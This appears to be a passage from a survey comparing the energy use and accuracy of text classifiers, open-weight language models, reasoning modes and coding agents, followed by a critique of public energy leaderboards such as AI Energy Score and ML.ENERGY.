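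The carbon figures are also hard to convert into energy. Luccioni and colleagues give the local grid's carbon intensity as 297.6 g per kWh, but dividing the emissions by the energy they list for the general-purpose models gives about 139 g. The ratios between models are still reliable because all the models ran in the same place. The energy columns are a better starting point for calculating joules.

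Within each general-purpose family, energy rose slowly with size. The largest Flan-T5 has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and used 3.2 times as much energy. Energy therefore grew roughly as parameter count to the power 0.3, an exponent near the bottom of the range da Silva Barros and colleagues later published for other tasks. We expect a low exponent when the chip handles one short input at a time, because much of the power it draws is the same whichever model is loaded.

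The specialised models compared less well on accuracy than on energy. On text classification, the general-purpose models were more accurate on average, and the accuracy of the specialised ones varied widely even at similar sizes. This may be because at least three of the eight specialised classifiers were built for tweets, while all three test sets consist of film reviews. The result therefore reflects the choice of classifiers by download count more than the accuracy a classifier can reach after training on the right texts.

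Luccioni and colleagues also considered the argument that general-purpose models save training energy because one training run can serve many tasks. They put training and fine-tuning for BLOOMz-7B at about 59,000 kWh and inference at 0.0001 kWh per query, so inference overtakes training after about 590 million queries. A busy service soon uses up the energy saved on training. A person choosing among existing models has even less reason to count that saving, since the training energy has already been spent whichever model they download.

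### Sorting objections to a nuclear waste site

In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), Zschache and Hartwig of the German Environment Agency trained the small models on examples of the task they had to perform. Public authorities sometimes receive many objections to a project and have to send each to the right department. The test data were 378 public statements about where Germany should store its high-level radioactive waste, which the organisers had sorted into 14 topics.

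Simple classifiers were trained on half of the statements and tested on the other 189, and this was repeated with ten different splits. One type was logistic regression, a linear model that adds up weighted evidence for each topic, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Each classifier used one of three descriptions of the text: counts of words, weighted counts of two- and three-letter fragments, or a sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The embeddings came from a ready-made model with 278 million parameters.

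Eleven language models, four of them reasoning models, classified the same 189 test statements zero-shot, given a list of the 14 topic names. The table shows results on H100 GPUs, with energy converted to joules per statement.

| Model | Accuracy | Energy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, letter fragments | 41% | under 0.2 J |
| XGBoost, letter fragments | 47% | under 0.2 J |
| Linear, sentence embedding | 57% | 2.3 J |
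| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 112 J |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 106 J |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 926 J |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51% | 927 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B (reasoning) | 37% | 1,517 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B (reasoning) | 46% | 13,373 J |

The linear classifier with embeddings was the most accurate model and used about 1/400 as much energy as the best language model. The 70-billion-parameter reasoning model used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary Llama of the same size and was two points less accurate.

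The size of the gap is uncertain. The energy figures for the simple classifiers are rough, because the measuring tool sampled power every 15 seconds and the fastest classifiers finished in about a hundredth of a second. The tool also estimated the CPU's power from its rated maximum, which probably overstates the simple classifiers' energy use and so understates the gap. But the language model may also have used more energy than necessary. Qwen 2.5 7B took 36 seconds to label 189 short texts, which suggests that the requests ran one after another. In later tests of language models, Yang and Armour found that running requests this way uses 6.6 times as much energy per token on average as running them with a full queue. If batching reduced the language model's energy use by that factor and didn't change the embedding model's, the gap would shrink from 400-fold to about 60-fold.

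The accuracy comparison was also uneven, because the simple classifiers were trained on 189 labelled examples and the language models were given none. Two of the 14 topics were "geoWK" and "Anwendung geoWK" ("application of geoWK"), and a model given only these names can hardly determine which statements the organisers put under which. Examples in the prompt would probably have helped, but they would have added tokens for the models to process. Even the most accurate model was wrong on 43% of the statements, so none of these models could route objections without a person checking them.

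A powerful GPU saves energy only when the job uses enough of its capacity, so the newest chip can be a poor choice for small jobs. Llama 3.1 8B used 5.9 Wh for the 189 statements on an H100 but only 2.9 Wh on each of two weaker GPUs, the V100 and the A30. The reasoning version of the same model, which writes much more, used the least energy on the H100, at 80 Wh, compared with 138 Wh on the V100 and 176 Wh on the A30.

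Zschache and Hartwig also found that, on a given machine, running time and the number of GPUs together predicted energy use almost perfectly. On the H100 system, the energy in watt-hours was roughly (0.1 + 0.09 × number of GPUs) × seconds. The constants differed on the other two systems, so anyone using the formula has to fit it to their own machine.

### When the language model wins

Zschache and Hartwig repeated the test on four public datasets, using 200 training texts and 200 test texts from each. On every dataset, at least one language model was more accurate than the best simple classifier, which was always the linear classifier with embeddings. The table compares that classifier with the most accurate language model. The last column shows the language model's extra energy use divided by its gain in accuracy.

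| Dataset | Linear classifier | Best language model | Energy per text, language model | Extra energy per extra correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 79% | Jamba Mini 1.5, 91% | 151 J | about 1,300 J |
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | 43% | Qwen 2.5 72B, 68% | 688 J | about 2,700 J |
| News, four topics | 83% | Llama 3.1 70B, 88% | 615 J | about 12,000 J |
| Emotions, six kinds | 59% | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, 61% | 12,067 J | about 600,000 J |

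On the film reviews, two larger models tied with Jamba but used about four times as much energy. On the Yelp reviews, the largest model isn't clearly the best choice either. Qwen 2.5 7B labeled 60% of them correctly, using 81 J per review. That is most of the improvement from the linear classifier to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, for an eighth of the larger model's energy. Going from the linear classifier to the smaller Qwen takes about 470 J per extra correct label, and going from the smaller Qwen to the larger one takes about 7,600 J.

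The language models' two-point lead in emotion classification could be due to chance, and it took more than 12,000 J per text. The other three results may overstate how well language models would do on new material, because the datasets are public and popular and the models could have seen some of the test texts in training. That is less likely for the nuclear waste statements, which are obscure and in German, and on those the linear classifier outperformed the language models.

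General-purpose models can also fail by answering in a form that the marking program doesn't recognise. This is probably why Qwen 2.5 7B scored 1% on the news topics, where guessing would score about 25%. A trained classifier can't fail this way because it always answers with one of its own labels.

### When a small specialised model is enough

The best simple classifier in these tests combined the two approaches. Its general-purpose embedding model, with 278 million parameters, had already been trained to represent the meaning of sentences, so the small classifier on top only had to learn the 14 topics. This combination suits high-volume work where the labels stay the same and examples exist. At the rates measured on the nuclear waste statements, classifying a million texts a day would use about 0.6 kWh a day with the embedding classifier and about 260 kWh with Qwen 2.5 72B. For 10,000 texts,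 the language model would use 2.6 kWh, and the time spent labelling examples may matter more than the electricity.

The first weakness of a specialised classifier is that it cannot assign a label it was not trained on. If the agency added a fifteenth topic, the classifier would put every statement about it under one of the old 14 until somebody collected examples and trained it again. With a language model, the agency would only have to add the topic to the list in the prompt, although the "geoWK" labels show that the name of a topic may not be enough.

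Too little training data is a related problem. With 189 examples and 14 topics, the classifier had about 13 training statements per topic. That was enough to beat the language models on statements whose technical vocabulary gives strong clues to the topic. On the Yelp reviews, it had about 40 examples per star rating and got only 43% right. Telling a three-star review from a four-star one depends on tone, and a linear model learns little about that from a few dozen examples. More labelled reviews would probably narrow the gap, but the study didn't test how many it would take.

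The third weakness is that a classifier trained on one kind of text may do badly on another, as the tweet models probably did on film reviews in the tests by Luccioni and colleagues. Its speed and low energy use stay the same, so nothing in the running system shows that its accuracy has dropped. The operator has to label a fresh sample by hand from time to time and check the classifier against it.

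## Measurements of open-weight language models

Language models are harder to compare than classifiers because their answers vary widely in length. A fair comparison has to record score and energy on the same questions and let each model generate answers of its usual length. Yang and Armour did this for 86 open-weight models in October 2026.

### How the test worked

The models came from eleven families, including Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and were released between July 2024 and August 2026. They had between 0.8 and 400 billion parameters, and half were mixture-of-experts models. Yang and Armour counted some models twice because they listed a developer's FP8 version as a separate entry. If users could switch off a model's reasoning mode, Yang and Armour tested the model both ways. They call each combination of model and mode a serving configuration, and tested 134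 of them.

The models fall into three groups by memory needs, each with a reference machine. The smallest models ran on a gaming GPU (the RTX 5090, with 32 GB), the middle group on a workstation GPU (the RTX PRO 6000, with 96 GB), and the largest on a server with eight H100s. The middle group also ran on three other machines, bringing the total to six.

Every configuration answered the same questions from seven benchmarks.

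| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Output budget (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | 8K |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 1,000 | 16K |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science | 198 | 32K |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 500 | 16K |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | Competition mathematics | 60 | 32K |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing programs | 175 | 32K |
| BFCL | Calling software tools | 2,073 | 4K per turn |

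Yang and Armour used saturated serving, sending 1.5 times as many requests at once as the server would accept. They read the GPUs' power sensors while the models answered the benchmark questions, so the measurements include the extra energy a model used to write long answers. They also dropped the first 10% and the last 15% of each run, when the chip was filling up or emptying, so the results apply to a chip that is constantly busy.

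### Averaging seven benchmarks

A configuration's overall score is the average of its seven benchmark scores. For energy, Yang and Armour used the geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the seven figures. In a simple sum, LiveCodeBench would have made up 25–29% of a typical configuration's energy and IFEval only 3–5%, so the total would mostly have reflected the length of a model's programming answers.

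Suppose a model uses 10 Wh on one benchmark and 1,000 Wh on another. The plain average is 505 Wh, and halving the energy on the first benchmark barely changes it. The geometric mean is 100 Wh, and halving the energy on either benchmark lowers it to 71 Wh. The choice of average made little difference to the order of the models, with a correlation of at least 0.985 between the two rankings.

The resulting figure is the energy for one pass through a typical benchmark. Dividing it by 380, the approximate geometric mean of the seven question counts, gives a rough figure per question.

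### The score–energy frontier

The main comparison covers 82 configurations, with a separate frontier for each reference machine. Only 21 lie on a frontier. The median configuration off the frontier used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as the lowest-energy configuration that scored at least as well on the same machine, and the largest gap was 27-fold.

These multiples partly address an objection in *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, that a frontier doesn't distinguish among the models off it. A model that uses 1.1 times the energy of a better rival is still a reasonable choice, but one that uses 27 times the energy is not.

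The 27-fold gap seems to be between two models of similar size on the workstation GPU. IBM's Granite-4.2-30b, with reasoning mode on, scored 77.6 points and used 1,307 Wh, or roughly 12,400 J per question. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with reasoning mode off, scored 79.5 points and used 49 Wh, or roughly 460 J per question. Granite uses all 30 billion of its parameters for every token, while Gemma uses only 4 billion. Reasoning mode multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average in this study, and Chung and colleagues found that a dense model used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts model of about the same total size. Together these would explain a gap of about 13-fold. The remaining factor of two probably comes from unusually long answers or some other feature of Granite.

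To check whether chance could have decided which configurations were on the frontier, Yang and Armour randomly varied the scores and energy figures by about as much as repeated runs differ, then recalculated the frontiers 2,000 times. Eighteen of the 21 configurations stayed on in at least 85% of the draws, and the other three were near-ties with a neighbour. The choice of benchmarks matters more. Only 16 of the 21 stay on the frontier whichever benchmark is left out, so for someone who mainly needs programming, for example, the results on that benchmark are a better guide.

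On each of the three machines, a reasoning configuration had the highest score, but a configuration without reasoning came within five points of it using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. On the gaming GPU, the configuration without reasoning was Qwen3.5-9B. Of the 21 configurations on the frontiers, 15 did not use reasoning.

Energy per correct answer varies just as widely. Among the 29 configurations that scored at least 80% on AIME, it ranged from 1.5 Wh for gpt-oss-120b at its medium reasoning setting to 50 Wh for GLM-4.7 with reasoning. These two ran on different machines, so the gap isn't due to the models alone. Accuracy was a poor guide to energy use. In every five-point accuracy band between 40% and 90%, the configuration that used the most energy per correct answer used 12 to 36 times as much as the one that used the least.

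### Reasoning mode with the same parameters

Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of runs, each with the same model on the same machine, with reasoning on in one run and off in the other. This kept other differences between models from affecting the comparison. Reasoning raised the overall score by a median of 4.5 points and multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average.

The energy increase was fairly consistent, but the gain in score depended heavily on the model family. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points and the GLM models 12.0, while the Qwen models lost 0.7. Eight of the 14 Qwen pairs scored lower with reasoning on, and these were the only losses among the 44 pairs. Models that scored well without reasoning tended to gain less, partly because they had less room to improve.

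### How the output budget changes the result

Some of the Qwen losses come from the limit on answer length, because answers cut off before a conclusion count as wrong. With reasoning on, the share of answers that hit the limit rose from 3% to 17% on average. For the four Qwen configurations that lost the most, the share was 25–62%.

To estimate the effect of running out of tokens, Yang and Armour recalculated each score using only the finished answers. If a model gets 54 of 100 questions right and runs out of tokens on 40, its corrected score is 54 ÷ 0.6 = 90. With this correction, the four Qwen configurations would score 78–88, and reasoning configurations would take the top positions on every frontier. Configurations without reasoning that were already on a frontier would stay there.

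The correction is too generous, as Yang and Armour acknowledge. It assumes that the unfinished answers would have been right as often as the finished ones, and it adds no energy for finishing them. Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025), in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, found that reasoning models' wrong answers are longer than their right ones. A model that runs out of tokens on a question would therefore probably often have got it wrong anyway.

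Yang and Armour tested the effect of the token limit more directly by rerunning four reasoning configurations with budgets of up to 128K tokens. Going beyond 32K raised scores by 7–25 points on AIME 2026 and by 6–21 points on LiveCodeBench, but used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. On AIME 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from last of the four at 32K to first at the largest budget.

In the final doubling of the token budget, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning used 1 Wh for each extra point on AIME 2026, and GLM-5.3-Flash used 239 Wh. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so each is worth over three points and small differences are unreliable. But the small number of problems can't explain a gap of more than 200-fold.

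### Does the ranking hold on other hardware?

Yang and Armour ran the middle group of models on four machines to test whether a published energy comparison is useful to people with different chips. The energy rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the reference machine and each of the others. The frontier contained the same models on every machine, give or take one.

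A pair of older RTX A6000 cards used 1.9–2.2 times as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000. The GB10, a chip for small desktop computers, appeared to use 0.53–0.62 times as much, but its sensor reading leaves out memory, while the RTX PRO 6000's includes it. When Yang and Armour counted the whole GB10 package, its energy use was about the same as the RTX PRO 6000's.

The stable ranking makes it reasonable to choose a model from measurements on someone else's machine. But all four machines have Nvidia chips and enough memory for the models, and all ran at full load. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues found that the ranking of two models could change from one machine to another when requests were handled one at a time.

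### Why other studies report different costs for reasoning

Jin and colleagues ran plain and reasoning versions of Qwen2.5 in four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with a batch size of 16. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.66 on mathematics, close to Yang and Armour's average, but by 10.4 on programming and only 1.08 on common-sense questions. The increase was at most 97-fold, for a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of programming problems.

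*Energy costs of communicating with AI* (2025) covers 14 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It reports carbon emissions, calculated from measured energy at a fixed 480 g per kWh, so the ratios between models' emissions are also the ratios between their energy use. Reasoning modes emitted about four to six times as much as plain modes when the models could answer freely. The reasoning version of Cogito 70B emitted 50 times as much as the plain version when the plain version had to reply with a single word.

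*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller increase. Reasoning raised the energy Qwen3.8-27B used per AIME problem from 178,000 J to 313,000 J, a factor of 1.8.

Most of the disagreement comes from how much text each model generated without reasoning mode. Luo and colleagues' model generated about 6,000 tokens per AIME problem even with the mode off, so switching it on added only 75% more tokens. The increase can be far larger for a model that normally outputs one word. Batching also matters. Luo and colleagues ran one request at a time, and energy per token was practically the same in both modes. In saturated serving, long answers use more energy per token as well as more tokens.

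The studies also seem to disagree about whether reasoning is worth the energy. Jin and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 83.2% on MATH-500 using 135 Wh, while a plain 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% using 425 Wh. In Yang and Armour's study, however, most of the frontier configurations don't use reasoning. The difference is probably because Jin and colleagues' plain models, which never scored above 48.3% on MATH-500, lacked the additional training that helps a model correct itself. Many of the newer models that Yang and Armour tested do well without a reasoning mode, so reasoning has less room to improve their scores.

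The studies agree that reasoning helps little with recall. On common-sense benchmarks, Jin and colleagues' plain 1.5-billion-parameter model outscored the reasoning versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Jin and colleagues also tried generating five answers to each question and taking the most common one. This used 2.0 to 4.7 times as much energy, depending on the type of task, and gave little improvement. If the wrong answers all agree, voting helps only when the model is usually right. The majority of five answers is right 84% of the time when each answer has a 70% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time when each has a 40% chance.

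### Score per watt and score per joule

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran more than 20 models on chips ranging from a phone's to a data centre's, mostly one request at a time. They scored each model by dividing its accuracy by the average power the chip drew.

Accuracy per watt can favour the model that uses more energy, because it ignores how long the answer takes. On a B200, Qwen3-32B had 21% higher accuracy per watt than Qwen3-8B. The published figures imply that the chip drew about 253 W with either model, so the larger one scored higher only because it was more accurate. It also took longer to answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also calculated accuracy per joule, which accounts for time, and Qwen3-8B scored 47% higher on that measure.

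Comparisons between chips have the same problem. A phone ran a compressed 4-billion-parameter model at 9.5 W, and a workstation GPU ran it at 220 W, a 23-fold difference in power. But the phone took 36.8 seconds per question and the GPU took 2.5 seconds, so the phone used about 350 J per question and the GPU about 550 J. The phone was also 6.5 percentage points less accurate.

The number of requests a chip runs at once can change which model is most efficient. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested three models on a B200. With one request at a time, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest accuracy per joule, 25% below Qwen3-8B. With 64 requests at once, it had the highest, 26% above Qwen3-8B. These results don't support their statement that relative rankings stay stable as the batch grows. The stable ranking that Yang and Armour found across machines may therefore not hold for a lightly used chip.

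Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that models small enough to run locally could handle 88.7% of real chat and reasoning queries, counting a query as handled if any of the local models got it right. The best single model handled 71.3%, which is a better guide for someone who plans to install only one.

### Small models in thirteen languages

de Zarzà, Liz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Multilingual Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 79 reasoning problems in 13 languages to five models with 3.8 to 7.3 billion parameters. Energy varied up to threefold between models, and it had almost no relation to the score (a rank correlation of 0.11). Only four of the 65 combinations of model and language were on the frontier, three of them with Mistral-7B and one with Phi-4-mini.

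Four out of 65 is a much smaller share than Yang and Armour's 21 out of 82, but the two can't be compared directly because Yang and Armour drew three separate frontiers, while the 65 combinations share one. That single frontier compares a model answering in Spanish with another answering in Arabic. A user who needs Arabic can't save energy by asking in Spanish, so the frontier within each language matters more. De Zarzà and colleagues found that this frontier differs between languages.

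The narrow design also helps explain why energy and score were unrelated. The models were all small and could write at most 300 tokens, so extra energy had little chance to improve their answers. In Yang and Armour's much wider range, the highest scores do take more energy, although many configurations use a lot of energy without scoring well.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) counts arithmetic operations instead of joules. It reports that mixture-of-experts models lead the frontier, which fits the Gemma result, and that small models can reach the frontier by reasoning at length. This happened less often with measured energy, where only 6 of Yang and Armour's 42 reasoning configurations were on a frontier. The difference may be because operation counts leave out the extra memory traffic of long answers.

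### What these tests leave out

Yang and Armour included no models above 400 billion parameters, which were beyond their computing budget, and no closed models, because outsiders can't measure the energy use of a company's servers. Studies that include closed models have to estimate their energy use. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) assigns a fixed amount of electricity to each output token, 6.7 mWh for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.4 mWh for GPT-5.3-codex. A fixed figure can't account for batch size or answer length, both of which change energy per token several-fold.

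The seven benchmarks also don't include long agent tasks. An agent is a program in which a language model does a job in many steps, calling tools such as a file search or a test run and reading the results before continuing. Several groups measured agents in 2026. One popular test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

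*Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured GPU energy for two Qwen models, each working either as a single agent or in one of two systems that divide the job among several agents. The measurements exclude the power the GPU draws at idle. The table gives the average energy per attempt in kilojoules (1 kJ is 1,000 J).

| Set-up | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
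| Single agent | 10.3 kJ | 57.5 kJ |
| BOAD (several agents) | 17.5 kJ | 89.0 kJ |
| HyperAgent (several agents) | 25.6 kJ | 121.8 kJ |

The dense model has fewer parameters in total but used about five times as much energy. HyperAgent processed the fewest tokens but used the most energy, because energy use depended much more on how many tokens the agents wrote than on how many they read. With the dense model, writing a token took about 3.5 J, while reading a cached one took about 0.002 J. HyperAgent's agents often looked up the same files again and wrote out what they had found. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), which covers other software tasks, also reports that energy use generally rises as set-ups become more complex.

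Luo and colleagues measured a similar model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 50 tasks from the same benchmark and got 2,989 kJ per task, 52 times Cho and colleagues' figure for a single agent. That is about 830 Wh, or more than 16 charges of a 50 Wh laptop battery. Part of the gap arises because Luo and colleagues measured the whole server, and the GPUs drew only 56% of its power. Dividing their energy per task by their energy per token also implies that their agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per task, compared with 15,400 for Cho and colleagues' agent.

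That still leaves a roughly ninefold difference in GPU energy per token. Luo and colleagues spread the model over two GPUs, ran one task at a time, and counted the energy the GPUs used while waiting for tools to finish. Cho and colleagues subtracted idle power, which excludes much of that energy. Both figures are valid, but a server kept running for a single agent will use energy per token closer to Luo and colleagues' figure.

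### Energy per completed agent task

All the SWE-bench figures above are for attempts, whether or not the agent fixed the problem. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, charge failed attempts to the successful ones:

energy per completed task = S + F × (1 − p) ÷ p

S is the average energy of a successful attempt, F is the average energy of a failed one, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. If half the attempts succeed, there is one failure for each success, so the average energy used per success is S + F. If a quarter succeed, it is S + 3F.

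In a small test of agents by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.5 used 2.3 kJ per attempt on 80 command-line tasks, running on a server with eight H100s. It succeeded 39.7% of the time, so it used 5.8 kJ per success. On the same tasks, gpt-oss-120b used 3.1 kJ per attempt and succeeded 30.4% of the time, or 10.1 kJ per success. On a set of general research questions, MiniMax used 45 kJ per success and the smaller Qwen3-30B used 12 kJ, although Qwen got 8.6% of the questions right.

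Energy per completed task is undefined when an agent completes no tasks. *SWEnergy* (2025) tested agents built on small models, and one set-up with a Gemma model used an average of 216 kJ and resolved no issues.

Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, tested eight models on 11,621 goals and ranked them by energy per goal and by energy per successful goal. The first-place model differed between the two measures in 6 of 14 rankings, because some models used little energy but were often wrong. Agents used more energy per success than a single call to the same model in 41 of 45 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on a calculation task, where the agent used a calculator and the single call usually got the answer wrong.

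A simple rule explains the result. If an agent uses ten times as much energy per goal as a single call, it uses less energy per success only if it succeeds more than ten times as often. That is possible only if the single call fails more than 90% of the time. These goals could be achieved in one response, so the rule is not a reason to avoid agents for work such as repairing software, where a single call can't run the tests.

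Abkin and colleagues used their measure to check whether compressing a model saves energy when an agent completes a task. They ran 4-bit and 8-bit versions of two models on 29 tasks, from database queries to software repairs. The 4-bit versions used 6–16% less energy per token on average. But on a query that summarises sales by customer type, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B needed 59% more tokens to finish. Although it used 14% less energy per token and slightly less on tools and waiting, it used 29% more energy per completed task.

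The worst case was a task on which the 4-bit version used 3.5 times as much energy as the 8-bit one. In each of the three main experiments, only three tasks showed a reversal clearly larger than the variation between runs. These tasks differed between the two models, so an operator can't learn from one model which tasks will use more energy at 4 bits on another. Abkin and colleagues recommend measuring the intended model on the intended tasks, with the token and step limits it will have in use.

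## Public energy ratings and leaderboards

Few people who choose a model can run tests like these, so several groups publish energy figures. Some measure the energy and others estimate it, and their figures for the same model can differ widely.

### AI Energy Score

AI Energy Score rates models' energy use from one to five stars. Researchers at Hugging Face and the software company Salesforce led the project. Its first release, in February 2025, covered 166 models on ten tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025).

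For each task, the project took 1,000 inputs in equal parts from three public datasets. Text classifiers, for example, are tested on film reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. The project runs each model on the inputs ten times on Nvidia H100 hardware, one input at a time. The model's score is the average energy the GPU used, in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. The project also records CPU and memory energy but leaves them out of the score.

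The project sorts text generators into three classes by the hardware they need: one consumer GPU (class A), one data-centre GPU (class B) or several (class C). The limits are 20 billion parameters for class A and 66 billion for class B. The project's stated assumption is two bytes per parameter, but its formula gives those limits only at one byte. Microsoft's Phi-4, a class A model with nearly 15 billion parameters, takes up about 29 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than the 24 GB on the card that defines the class.

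### What a star means

The AI Energy Score project describes two rules for awarding stars as if they were the same. One divides the range between the lowest and highest energy figures into five equal parts. The other gives five stars to the fifth of models that use the least energy. The stars on its leaderboard fit the first rule, which gives most models a much higher rating.

In text classification, energy use ranges from 0.22 to 27.79 Wh, so each of the five star bands is about 5.5 Wh wide and every model below about 5.7 Wh gets five stars. Ten of the 13 models do, although the highest of the ten uses 19 times as much energy as the lowest. For finding answers in a passage, one very large model widens the range so much that 15 of 18 models get five stars, and the highest of these uses over 500 times as much energy as the lowest.

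The stars also depend on when the project tested a model. The project says it recalculates all the stars with each release, but the published stars look as if it rated each batch of models separately. These four text generators are all in class A.

| Model | Tested | Energy per 1,000 queries | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| aya-23-8B | February 2025 | 17.82 Wh | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | December 2025 | 18.35 Wh | 5 |
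| Phi-4 | February 2025 | 28.74 Wh | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | December 2025 | 34.39 Wh | 4 |

The December scale is longer because one small IBM model, Granite-4.0-h-tiny, used 81.82 Wh. If the project hadn't tested it, Gemma 3 4B would have had the highest energy use in the December range and received one star instead of four. The watt-hour figures don't depend on which other models were tested, so they are better than the stars for comparing two models.

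Neither the stars nor the watt-hours take accuracy into account. DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, uses the least energy of the text generators and has five stars. The project advises users to look at accuracy and speed as well, but it doesn't publish them beside the rating. The stars also have no minimum accuracy, whereas Da Silva Barros and colleagues required an efficient model to come close to the best score.

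### Do newer models use less energy?

The second release, in December 2025, added newer text generators and a separate test of reasoning mode. Its results give little evidence that newer models use less energy. Among the class A models without reasoning, median energy use was 9.4 Wh for the 32 tested in February and 18.4 Wh for the 12 tested in December. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain models of different sizes and some of the December models were already more than a year old.

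Google's Gemma 2B used 8.68 Wh, while Gemma 2 2B, its successor of about the same size, used 18.64 Wh. Gemma 3 4B used more energy than the original Gemma 7B (34.39 Wh against 18.90 Wh). Energy use hardly changed between Meta's Llama 2 7B (16.44 Wh) and Llama 3.1 8B (17.38 Wh).

Differences between the two test rounds could explain some of this. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a further-trained version of Phi-4 with the same number of parameters. With its reasoning switched off, it used 18.42 Wh in December, compared with 28.74 Wh for Phi-4 in February. Both models do the same amount of arithmetic per token, so the gap must come from the length of the answers or from the test software.

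### The case against one request at a time

AI Energy Score runs one query at a time so that differences in batch size can't affect the comparison. The drawback is that commercial services batch their requests, and batching cut energy per token by a factor of 6.6 in Yang and Armour's tests. The 2026 study *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* found that prominent public estimates based on unrealistic operating conditions overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20.

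The figures are too high by different factors for different models, which distorts the ranking. A single request leaves an H100 so idle that model size has little effect on energy use. SmolLM-135M used 7.28 Wh, SmolLM-360M used 8.10 Wh, and SmolLM-1.7B used 7.64 Wh, although the largest model is nearly 13 times the size of the smallest. These figures are almost no help in choosing among the three for a busy service. They are more realistic for a service that gets a query every few minutes, although they leave out the energy the chip uses while it waits.

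Hugging Face researchers used a very different set-up in *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (2025), running seven language models on a server with eight A100 GPUs and fixing the answer length at 25, 50 or 100 tokens. Phi-4 used 4.03 Wh for a 25-token answer, about 140 times the 0.029 Wh per query on the leaderboard. According to the post, batching would lower the figures.

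The ranking of the models in that test depended on answer length. With 25-token answers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used less than half as much energy as Phi-4 (1.84 Wh against 4.03 Wh). With 100-token answers, it used slightly more (8.31 Wh against 7.93 Wh). Any rating that uses a fixed answer length therefore favours some models over others.

### The ML.ENERGY Leaderboard

A group at the University of Michigan runs the ML.ENERGY Leaderboard, which is meant to reproduce the conditions of a busy commercial service. The group runs each model with vLLM, sends all the test requests at once and measures only while the batch is full (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*).

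The leaderboard reports measurements of each model at many batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, so each model has a curve of energy against speed instead of a single score. The user sets a limit on how long the model may take, and the leaderboard shows the configuration that uses the least energy within that limit. In a chat, the words only have to appear as fast as someone reads them, but a programmer waiting for finished code cares about the total time.

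The latency limit can change which chip uses less energy. Chung and colleagues compared the H100 and B200 at three limits, and the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. But when each token had to arrive within 50 milliseconds, a mixture-of-experts Qwen model used 53% less energy on two H100s than on one B200, because the two H100s together could run twice as many requests within the limit.

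Testing many batch sizes also reveals differences that testing one request at a time would miss. Phi-3 Small has 7 billion parameters and Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion, but in large batches the larger model can use less energy per answer. Phi-3 Mini's KV cache takes three times as much memory, so fewer requests fit on the chip.

ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, which added gpt-oss, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, a problem-solving task for reasoning models, and results on the B200. The energy use of open-weight models varies by a factor of up to 300 within some tasks, according to the University of Michigan's *AI energy use*. The leaderboard covers only open-weight models, but companies can run the software on their own closed models.

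The ML.ENERGY leaderboard measures each model at the length of its own answers without checking whether they are right, so a model that gives short, wrong answers looks efficient. It also assumes a full queue of requests, which makes its figures too low for a lightly used service. AI Energy Score has the opposite problem, with figures that are too high for a busy service.

### MLPerf Power

MLPerf is the computer industry's standard set of speed tests for machine learning. Companies submit results for their own hardware. MLPerf Power is the part that covers energy, and its results include energy per inference and inferences per joule. Reporting energy is optional, as AI Energy Score points out, and MLPerf's main purpose is still to measure speed.

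MLPerf sets a minimum accuracy for each workload, which AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY don't. However, it compares hardware and software systems running prescribed workloads, so it can help a company decide which server to buy but offers little help to someone choosing among thousands of models on a hub.

### The French government's ranking

compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* is a public ranking of chatbots run by the French government. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The ranking turns their votes into a satisfaction score, and it does show energy, in milliwatt-hours (mWh) per 1,000 tokens.

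compar:IA estimates energy use with the EcoLogits method, which calculates it from the number of parameters and the type of architecture, without running the model. The ranking gives no energy figure for closed models.

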